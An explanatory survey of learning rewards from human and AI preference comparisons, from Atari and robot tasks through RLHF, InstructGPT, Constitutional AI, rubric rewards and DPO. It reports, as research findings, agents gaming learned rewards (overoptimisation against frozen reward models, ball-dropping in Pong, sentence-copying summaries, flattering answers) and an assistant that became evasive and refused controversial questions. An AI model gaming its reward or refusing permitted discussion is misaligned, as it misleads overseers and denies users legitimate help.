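People can only compare behaviour that the agent shows. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before scoring anything. An agent that presses buttons at random never gets near the key, so its clips all look equally bad. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this by having a person play first.

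1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine rounds of each game.
2. The agent learns to copy the expert.
3. The agent plays, a labeller compares pairs of its clips, and the program fits a first reward model.
4. The agent trains on the reward model. It keeps the demonstrations in memory and continues to learn from them, while the labeller answers new queries.

The full version used 6,800 answers over 50 million steps. In some runs the program also added comparisons automatically, pairing each early clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and recording the expert's clip as the better one. The table shows the scores for this version, with a synthetic labeller giving the other answers, next to those of the same algorithm with the true reward.

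| Game | Expert's average | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
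| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The labeller had judged less than 1 percent of the agent's steps, so scores in the same range as those for the true reward are a good result. Seaquest is the clear failure. The player commands a submarine and should pick up divers and bring them to the surface, but the agent never learned to surface. One reason is that a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. The labeller gives the same answer whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other pairs that connect the small reward to the large one. In Seaquest, it failed to learn how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies.

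Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat copying demonstrations alone in at least seven of the nine games. Comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations produced better results than 6,800 without. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Enduro, demonstrations made results worse because the expert did not play well.

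In further runs, contractors replaced the synthetic labeller. Agents trained on their labels did better in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the contractors tried to teach the agent. In Pong and Breakout they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which carry no penalty in the game, and the agent became passive. Similar hints had helped with Ant and Enduro a year earlier, so it seems hard to predict whether they will help or harm. The contractors also got 5 to 10 percent of the answers wrong, but in tests, deliberate errors at that rate had little effect outside Montezuma's Revenge.

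Ibarz and colleagues then tested the finished reward models by taking the model from a successful run, freezing it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original task, since the reward was good from the first step, but the new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model scored too highly. This is known as *overoptimisation*, where continued training raises the learned reward while true quality falls.

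The reward model had the same kind of loopholes during the original training, but the agent did not exploit them for long, because the next batch of clips showed the behaviour and the labeller marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in performance during that training, especially with noisy answers, but they found lasting exploitation only when the model was frozen. The 2017 Pong result is consistent with this. New queries during training therefore add data and also show people the agent's latest exploits.

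### Getting by with fewer queries

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, went after two kinds of waste. The first is in the early queries. An untrained robot twitches on the floor, and a person who has to choose between two clips of twitching can't say much. In PEBBLE, the robot therefore explores on its own before anyone answers a question. It earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

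$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert ,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among those in its memory. A familiar state has close neighbours and earns little, while an unfamiliar one earns a lot. After 10,000 steps of this, the robot moves in enough different ways for people to have something to compare.

The second source of waste is that policy-gradient algorithms throw away experience. PEBBLE stores all of it and uses an *off-policy* algorithm, which can keep learning from the behaviour of earlier policies. The stored rewards came from earlier reward models, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them each time the reward model changes. This takes some computing but no human time.

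On three simulated walking and running robots, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic answers performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 answers. On the four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding exploration improved it further.

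The researchers also trained some robots themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, although the comparison is rough because there is no score for a backflip. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, while a robot trained on comparisons walked on both legs after 200 human answers.

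Tasks that involved handling objects, such as opening a drawer, took many more answers, with budgets ranging from 2,500 to 50,000 synthetic ones. At four seconds each, 50,000 answers would take one person about 55 hours.

*Active selection*, choosing the most informative pairs to ask about, has helped less consistently. Wilson and colleagues had used it to cut queries by about 90% on mountain car. With neural networks, picking pairs by disagreement sometimes hurt performance in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it slowed training without improving on random choice. PEBBLE picks the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to 0.5. This gave higher returns than random choice on the four-legged robot, averaged over ten runs, but no extra benefit on two simpler robots.

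Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) confirmed the gain on the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods. Picking pairs by disagreement or by closeness to 0.5 beat random choice there, but picking pairs to be as varied as possible did not. The successful rules also drew more answers of "equally good" than random choice did. These answers are still useful, because a tie corrects a reward model that has scored the two clips very differently. Active selection seems worth using on hard tasks, but it saves queries less reliably than exploration and relabelling do.

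### Labellers who make mistakes

Most of these results depend on synthetic labellers that never make a mistake. B-Pref replaced them with simulated people who have particular faults. Each one knows the true reward $r$ and chooses between two clips of $H$ steps with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\big[r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\big]\Big).$$

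This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. A larger $\beta$ makes the choice more consistent, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the end of the clip count for more than the beginning. The six labellers are:

- *Oracle*, which always picks the clip with the higher return.
- *Stochastic*, which has $\beta = 1$ and so follows the plain Bradley-Terry model.
- *Mistake*, which behaves like Oracle but gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.
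- *Skip*, which refuses to answer if both clips are poor.
- *Equal*, which calls a tie if the returns are close.
- *Myopic*, which has $\gamma = 0.9$. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65 percent of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method with each labeller on two walking robots and two object-handling tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, none of which ever gives a wrong answer. Skip and Equal were even more useful than Oracle on the four-legged robot, so letting people decline a question may help. Both methods often did badly with Mistake and Stochastic. Softening the labels, a variant of the allowance for random answers, brought only marginal gains in a test on one of the walking robots.

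Oddly, making 10 percent of the answers wrong did far more damage here than in most of the Atari games. The walking robots had at most 2,000 answers, compared with 6,800 in the Atari runs, so their errors may have had less chance to average out, but nobody has tested this explanation. The simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. Each simulated labeller has only one fault, and the Mistake labeller errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, while a real person presumably errs more when the clips are confusing.

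Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied real human feedback from an earlier project called GUIDE. In that project, 50 people watched agents learn three games (bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide-and-seek) and continuously gave scores between −1 and 1. Each person spent five minutes on bowling and ten on each of the other games. Ji and Chen searched the records for pairs of moments that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart. They found that the same person had often given very different scores to the two moments in a pair.

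They attribute this to people's standards changing as the agent learns, which Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009. The evidence is limited to plots and examples. It is consistent with this explanation, but it does not distinguish changing standards from inattention or slow responses.

If standards drift slowly, scores given a few seconds apart should still be comparable. Pref-GUIDE therefore converts the scores into comparisons:

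1. Take ten consecutive scores, which cover about five seconds.
2. Compare every pair, which gives 45 comparisons.
3. Record a tie if the two scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, and otherwise a preference for the higher one.
4. Move along and repeat, then fit a reward model to all the comparisons from that person.

After the person leaves, the reward model provides the feedback, and the agent trains for another 15 to 50 minutes. Ji and Chen compared this method with GUIDE, which fits its reward model to the scores directly. Comparisons produced better agents in all three games for the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, but slightly worse agents in the treasure hunt across all 50 people. Comparing nearby scores removes slow drift, but it can't correct feedback that is mostly noise.

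A second version combines the group's judgments by training a new reward model on labels from each person's model. The label for each pair of clips is the share of models that rate one clip above the other. This version gave the best agents for both groups of people, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a reward that experts had written. Combining everyone's comparisons into one data set worked better in bowling but not in the two harder games, where people's answers contradicted each other.

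The study supports the old argument that relative judgments change less than scores do when people's standards shift. But none of the 50 people compared two clips, so it doesn't measure how consistently people answer actual queries.

### Learning from recordings

Another way to save effort is to use existing recordings of behaviour. People compare some of the recorded clips, and the program fits a reward model to their answers, then uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step. An *offline* reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy from the recordings alone, so no robot has to move during training. But the agent also never shows any new behaviour, so people can't spot and correct a loophole in the reward model.

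A reward model fitted to few answers can be poor from the start. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, fitted one for two tasks on a simulated walking robot and plotted its rewards against the true ones. The fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and policies based on them earned substantially less than policies based on the true reward.

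To solve this, they have the program learn as much as possible before it uses any answers. From unlabelled recordings, it learns to describe each step by a vector $B(s,a)$, a list of up to a few hundred numbers. It also learns a second set of vectors, which describe where the robot is heading, so that multiplying the two predicts how often the robot will reach a given step later. At the same time, it learns a policy that takes an extra input $z$, a vector that specifies the task. Each $z$ stands for a different reward, $z \cdot B(s,a)$, and the program trains the policy on many of these rewards.

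The human answers then only have to pick out the right $z$. If $\bar B(\tau)$ is the average of $B$ over a clip, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(z \cdot [\bar B(\tau_w) - \bar B(\tau_l)]\big).$$

This is logistic regression again. The score is a weighted sum, like the one Akrour and colleagues used in 2011, but the program now learns much richer features. The loss is convex, so the search for $z$ can't get stuck in a poor local solution. General-purpose features may not separate the clips people like from those they don't, so the program also adjusts $B$ in a second stage, where the loss is no longer convex.

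Yang and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed earlier offline methods on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks. It achieved competitive or better results with substantially fewer answers, and still performed well when some answers were wrong.

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, instead of fitting a new model for each task. They then applied it to tasks that were not in its training data. Robometer starts from a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. Given a video and a written instruction, it estimates at every frame how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1, and this estimate serves as the reward.

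Training it on successful recordings is simple, since the frame halfway through can count as 0.5. Failures are harder. If a robot carries a marker to the pen holder and drops it, what number should each frame get? Earlier models of this kind mostly left failures out. Robometer uses them in comparisons, where the model sees two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. A program creates the pairs automatically, in one of three ways:

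- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed or less complete one at the same task.
- It pairs two videos of different tasks and gives the instruction for only one of them.
- It pairs a successful video with a copy that runs partly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

Robometer receives eight frames from each video, so it can't infer the preference from their length. It has separate outputs for progress and preference, whereas the reward networks of 2017 added up their rewards to predict the preference. The comparisons influence Robometer's reward only because both outputs share the same underlying network.

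Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions, checking whether it put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at a task in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone. Adding comparisons to the training raised the score to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 66 to 82 percent.

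Robometer's rewards also worked on physical robots. One robot arm started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded at a simple task 20 percent of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85 percent of the time. With RoboReward, an earlier model that grades videos from 1 to 5, it reached 55 percent, partly because RoboReward often gave a 5 for picking up the wrong object. In two tasks where policies learned from fixed recordings, some expert and some poor, those trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

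The comparisons come from known outcomes and edited videos, so they train the model to recognize whether a robot did what the instruction asked, not which of two successful attempts a person would prefer. A robot that wipes the table clean might get the same reward as one that bangs into the chairs while doing it. Robometer also relies on visual input alone, so it may not detect a weak grip until the robot drops the glass.

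## Preference training of language models, from 2019

In 2019, Christiano and others at OpenAI applied the method, previously used for robots and games, to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used people's choices between a language model's outputs to train it to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program writes an answer by drawing one token after another. The model is therefore already a policy. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

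Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, treat the whole answer as one action. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer with a single number, and the episode ends. This makes the task a *bandit* problem, meaning one with no later steps to plan for.

Some difficulties of preference training for robots don't arise with language models. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so people don't have to compare different situations, such as a nearly clean table and a spilled bowl of soup. The zero point of the reward also no longer matters, because each answer receives its reward once, regardless of length. The training algorithm still adjusts probabilities token by token, with the entire reward given at the last token.

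The bigger change is that a language model can write fluently before anybody compares its outputs, whereas the robots of 2017 started out moving randomly. People therefore have something to judge from the first query, but training can now also damage abilities the model already has.

### Three stages of training

The pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues used became the standard one:

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* People write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the program trains the model to predict them.
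2. *Reward modelling.* The model writes several answers to each prompt, people compare them, and the program fits a reward model to their choices.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. This layer computes the score as a weighted sum of numbers that represent the prompt and answer. Training adjusts both the weights and the network that produces those numbers. In the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model in 2020, the layer would receive 12,288 such numbers, according to Liu and colleagues.

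Reading a prompt takes time, so Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine answers to each one. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented the overfitting and reduced computation.

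All three OpenAI studies described here used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) for the last stage. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

### Reward minus a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tried rewarding positive sentiment and nothing else. The model produced text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

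$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen *reference* model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models, so the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

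Suppose that someone asks how to get wine out of a tablecloth. Answer A gives sensible instructions. Answer B buries them in compliments about the tablecloth, which the reward model happens to overrate. Training has so far raised the probability of both answers to 0.20. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios count.)

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 2 | 3 |
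| Probability under the reference model | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Probability under the current policy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| Reward after penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| Reward after penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.65 | 0.35 |

B still wins with the weak penalty, but A wins with the strong one, and they tie when $\beta$ is about 0.22. B's penalty shrinks as B becomes less probable, so training settles at a balance. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The penalty doesn't measure quality, so it would penalize an excellent answer just as heavily if the reference model almost never wrote it.

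*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the text similar to the reward model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep their stories coherent, because their labellers judged only style.

Language models use the same comparisons, logistic loss and loop as robots. The penalty requires a reference policy worth staying close to, but it isn't specific to language models. A robot that starts from a general-purpose policy, like the arm in the Robometer tests, could also use the penalty, though one that starts from random movements has no such policy. Whether to treat the whole output as one action depends more on the task. A language model that works as an agent takes many steps and sees the result of each,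 much as a robot does.

### Stories and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 774 million *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in the network). Labellers read an excerpt from a book and picked either the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After training on about 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred over the original model's in 86 to 88 percent of comparisons. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

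For summarization, training used 60,000 human choices. Labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one for 96 percent of posts from the forum Reddit and 84 percent of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news. Labellers slightly preferred a program that returned the text's first three sentences.

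Labellers had instructions to mark down errors but none about copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and a hurried labeller can check them quickly. The copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples.

Labellers often disagreed. On the Reddit task, where they picked the best of four summaries, two labellers made the same choice 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Even two of the researchers agreed only 61 percent of the time. An earlier version of the study asked for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as labellers got used to the improving text, as Knox and Stone had suspected they would.

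One night, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still favoured fluent text. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward encouraged it, and the model was writing only explicit text by the time the researchers woke up.

The study showed that a few thousand human choices could steer a pretrained model. The team also concluded that their main problem was label quality. They had collected the labels continuously during training and could not check them in time.

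Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in large batches, trained their labellers, and answered questions in a shared chat room. When choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post, labellers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time. Researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so more instruction could add little. The published data set has 64,832 comparisons.

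People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times its size, which had only imitated human-written summaries, 43 percent of the time. Some of the advantage came from the models trained on comparisons writing longer summaries. For a version with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap. After correcting for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

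This result supported a stronger claim for preference training on text than earlier work had. Imitation treats a made-up fact and an unusual synonym as the same kind of error, and it copies bad examples along with good ones. With training on comparisons, the model wrote better summaries than the people whose writing it had first imitated. The labelling took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues were unable to put the same effort into collecting better summaries to imitate, so some of the benefit may come from careful human work rather than from comparisons. They also found that optimising too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse.

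### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended preference training from one task to the varied requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. About 40 contractors wrote answers or ranked them. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000, and reinforcement learning 31,000, with no further labels needed for the last stage. With four to nine answers per prompt, the rankings imply between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, a rate similar to that in the summary task.

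The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes. Labellers preferred the largest, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of this improvement, and training on comparisons added to it. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, and it was no less biased.

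Training the largest model added 60 petaflop/s-days of computing to the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed, an increase of less than 2 percent. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building larger models. Preference training, which had been a way to improve one task at a time, now looked like a way to make a general model useful with little extra computing.

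Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation into English. Ouyang and colleagues call this decline an *alignment tax*. Raising $\beta$ did not fully restore performance, and it reduced the reward. They had more success adding the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log \pi(x)]$, which rewards the model for predicting text from its original training data.

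What InstructGPT learned depended on which contractors judged its outputs and what instructions they received. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and for most comparisons only one of them gave a judgment. A separate group who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT's outputs about as much as the original contractors did, so the model had not just fitted individual quirks. However, this group came from the same agencies.

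Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

### Comparisons by AI models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic used similar comparisons to make an assistant both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two answers or, when they were trying to provoke harmful answers, the more harmful one. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80 percent of the data. The assistant became evasive and often refused to discuss controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

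Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgments of harm with those of a language model:

1. They wrote 16 principles. One asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
2. A helpful model answered prompts designed to bring out harmful text, criticised its own answers under these principles, and rewrote them. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
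3. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model read both, together with a randomly chosen principle, and answered a multiple-choice question about which was better.
4. They fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and then ran reinforcement learning as before.

The AI labels are probabilities, so they carry more information than a simple choice of winner. If the judging model gives option A a probability of 0.8, the loss counts the comparison as 80 percent of a win for A and 20 percent for B, just as Christiano and colleagues had counted a tie as half a win for each option. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

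At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite even, because the older human labels came from workers who had simply looked for harm, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

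Written principles were also easier to change than human labels. With labels, a new policy on evasiveness means hiring people to compare thousands of answers again. When Bai and colleagues noticed that overtrained models lectured users, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for", they rewrote some of the principles, which seemed to help. A person can also read all sixteen principles, which isn't practical with a hundred thousand labels.

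People still wrote the principles, made the helpfulness comparisons, and judged the finished assistants. They do less in some later work. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model for stories largely on pairs where the votes of several AI models mostly agree. This produces consistent labels, but the votes may reflect preferences that readers don't share.

### Answers a program can check

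A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or run tests on code, and give a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It needs no labellers to compare answers and no fitted reward model, but as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out, it depends on having a right answer to check against.

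*Rubrics* extend the idea to questions without one. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model marks each criterion as met or not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a common mistake 0.9. If a medical answer has one criterion of each kind and misses only the important one, its reward is $2.2/2.9 = 0.76$. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward.

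Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
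| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

HealthBench grades by rubric, which probably favours models trained on rubrics. But in a separate experiment, rubric training also raised scores on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 percent relative to the plain AI judge. A generic rubric applied to every prompt did poorly. The rubric scores in the table come from a version in which the judge reads all the criteria and gives an overall mark itself. This did better than the weighted sum, but made it harder to see where a reward came from.

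Reference answers from human experts remained useful, even though an AI model could turn them into rubrics as well as people could. Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### What people still compare

The leading laboratories publish little about how much they still rely on human comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, says the company engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It describes the goal of this stage of training as behaviour that fits a written constitution, so human choices and written principles are both still in use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model lists preference data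 used during reinforcement learning, user feedback from thumbs buttons, and data generated by other AI models, but does not separate human preferences from AI ones.

According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is not publicly known. Cost is one reason to use AI labels. In Lambert's example, a small contract for human preference data costs about \$500,000 and runs for six weeks, and he expects teams to discard much of the early batches. The answers being compared should also come from a model close to the one in training, so old comparisons become less useful as models change. Many new teams use no human data. Where laboratories do pay people, much of the work besides comparing answers is now writing prompts and difficult tasks.

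*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons of long research reports to train a model that writes a rubric for each request. Scoring with these rubrics identified the report that people preferred in about 65 percent of new pairs, a better result than with general rubrics written by people.

Human comparisons seem most useful where, as the Anthropic researchers put it in 2022, people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Pictures are a good example. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to about 5 million human votes between images, roughly 75 times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues published. A public website collected the votes between April 2025 and June 2026. The resulting reward reflects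 composition and general appeal, but does not explicitly measure whether the picture contains what the user asked for. Separate scores reward requested content and penalise unwanted additions, and a further penalty discourages reward exploits seen in earlier models.

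## Training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model

The three-stage pipeline for language models uses comparisons to train a reward model, then uses that model to train the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities until they predict which answers people chose. Wilson and colleagues had already learned policies from comparisons without a reward in 2012, but they had to define a distance between trajectories, which DPO does not require. Rafailov's team tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

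### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the usual objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. As the previous section mentioned, the best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

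To see why this is the best policy, use the formula to replace $r$ in the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_r(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy.

Unfortunately, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

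$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and the term cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown best policy, and minimise the cross-entropy loss:

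$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w^i \mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^i \mid x^i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l^i \mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^i \mid x^i)}\right).$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the *implicit reward* and prove that it can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot determine anyway.

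Of the two earlier answers about the wine-stained tablecloth, A gives sensible instructions, B is full of compliments, and a labeller prefers A. The table shows the loss for this comparison with $\beta = 0.5$ at the start of training, after some progress, and for the policy from the previous section that had learned to flatter.

| | Start | Some progress | Flattering policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reference: 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
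| Probability of B (reference: 0.001) | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| Implicit reward of A | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Implicit reward of B | 0 | −0.35 | 2.65 |
| Predicted chance that a person prefers A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.41 | 2.40 |

Training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, weighting each update by one minus the predicted chance that A is preferred. The weight is therefore 0.91 for the flattering policy and 0.33 after some progress. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

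The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. A policy that halves the probability of A and cuts that of B to an eighth has the same loss as the one in the middle column, although it is less likely than before to give the good answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists this problem, called *likelihood displacement*, among the known failures of direct methods and attributes it to the limits of a fixed data set.

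If A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can keep widening the gap indefinitely. A variant called identity preference optimisation replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between the gap and a target of 1. Other variants drop the reference model, or use a "good" or "bad" label for each answer.

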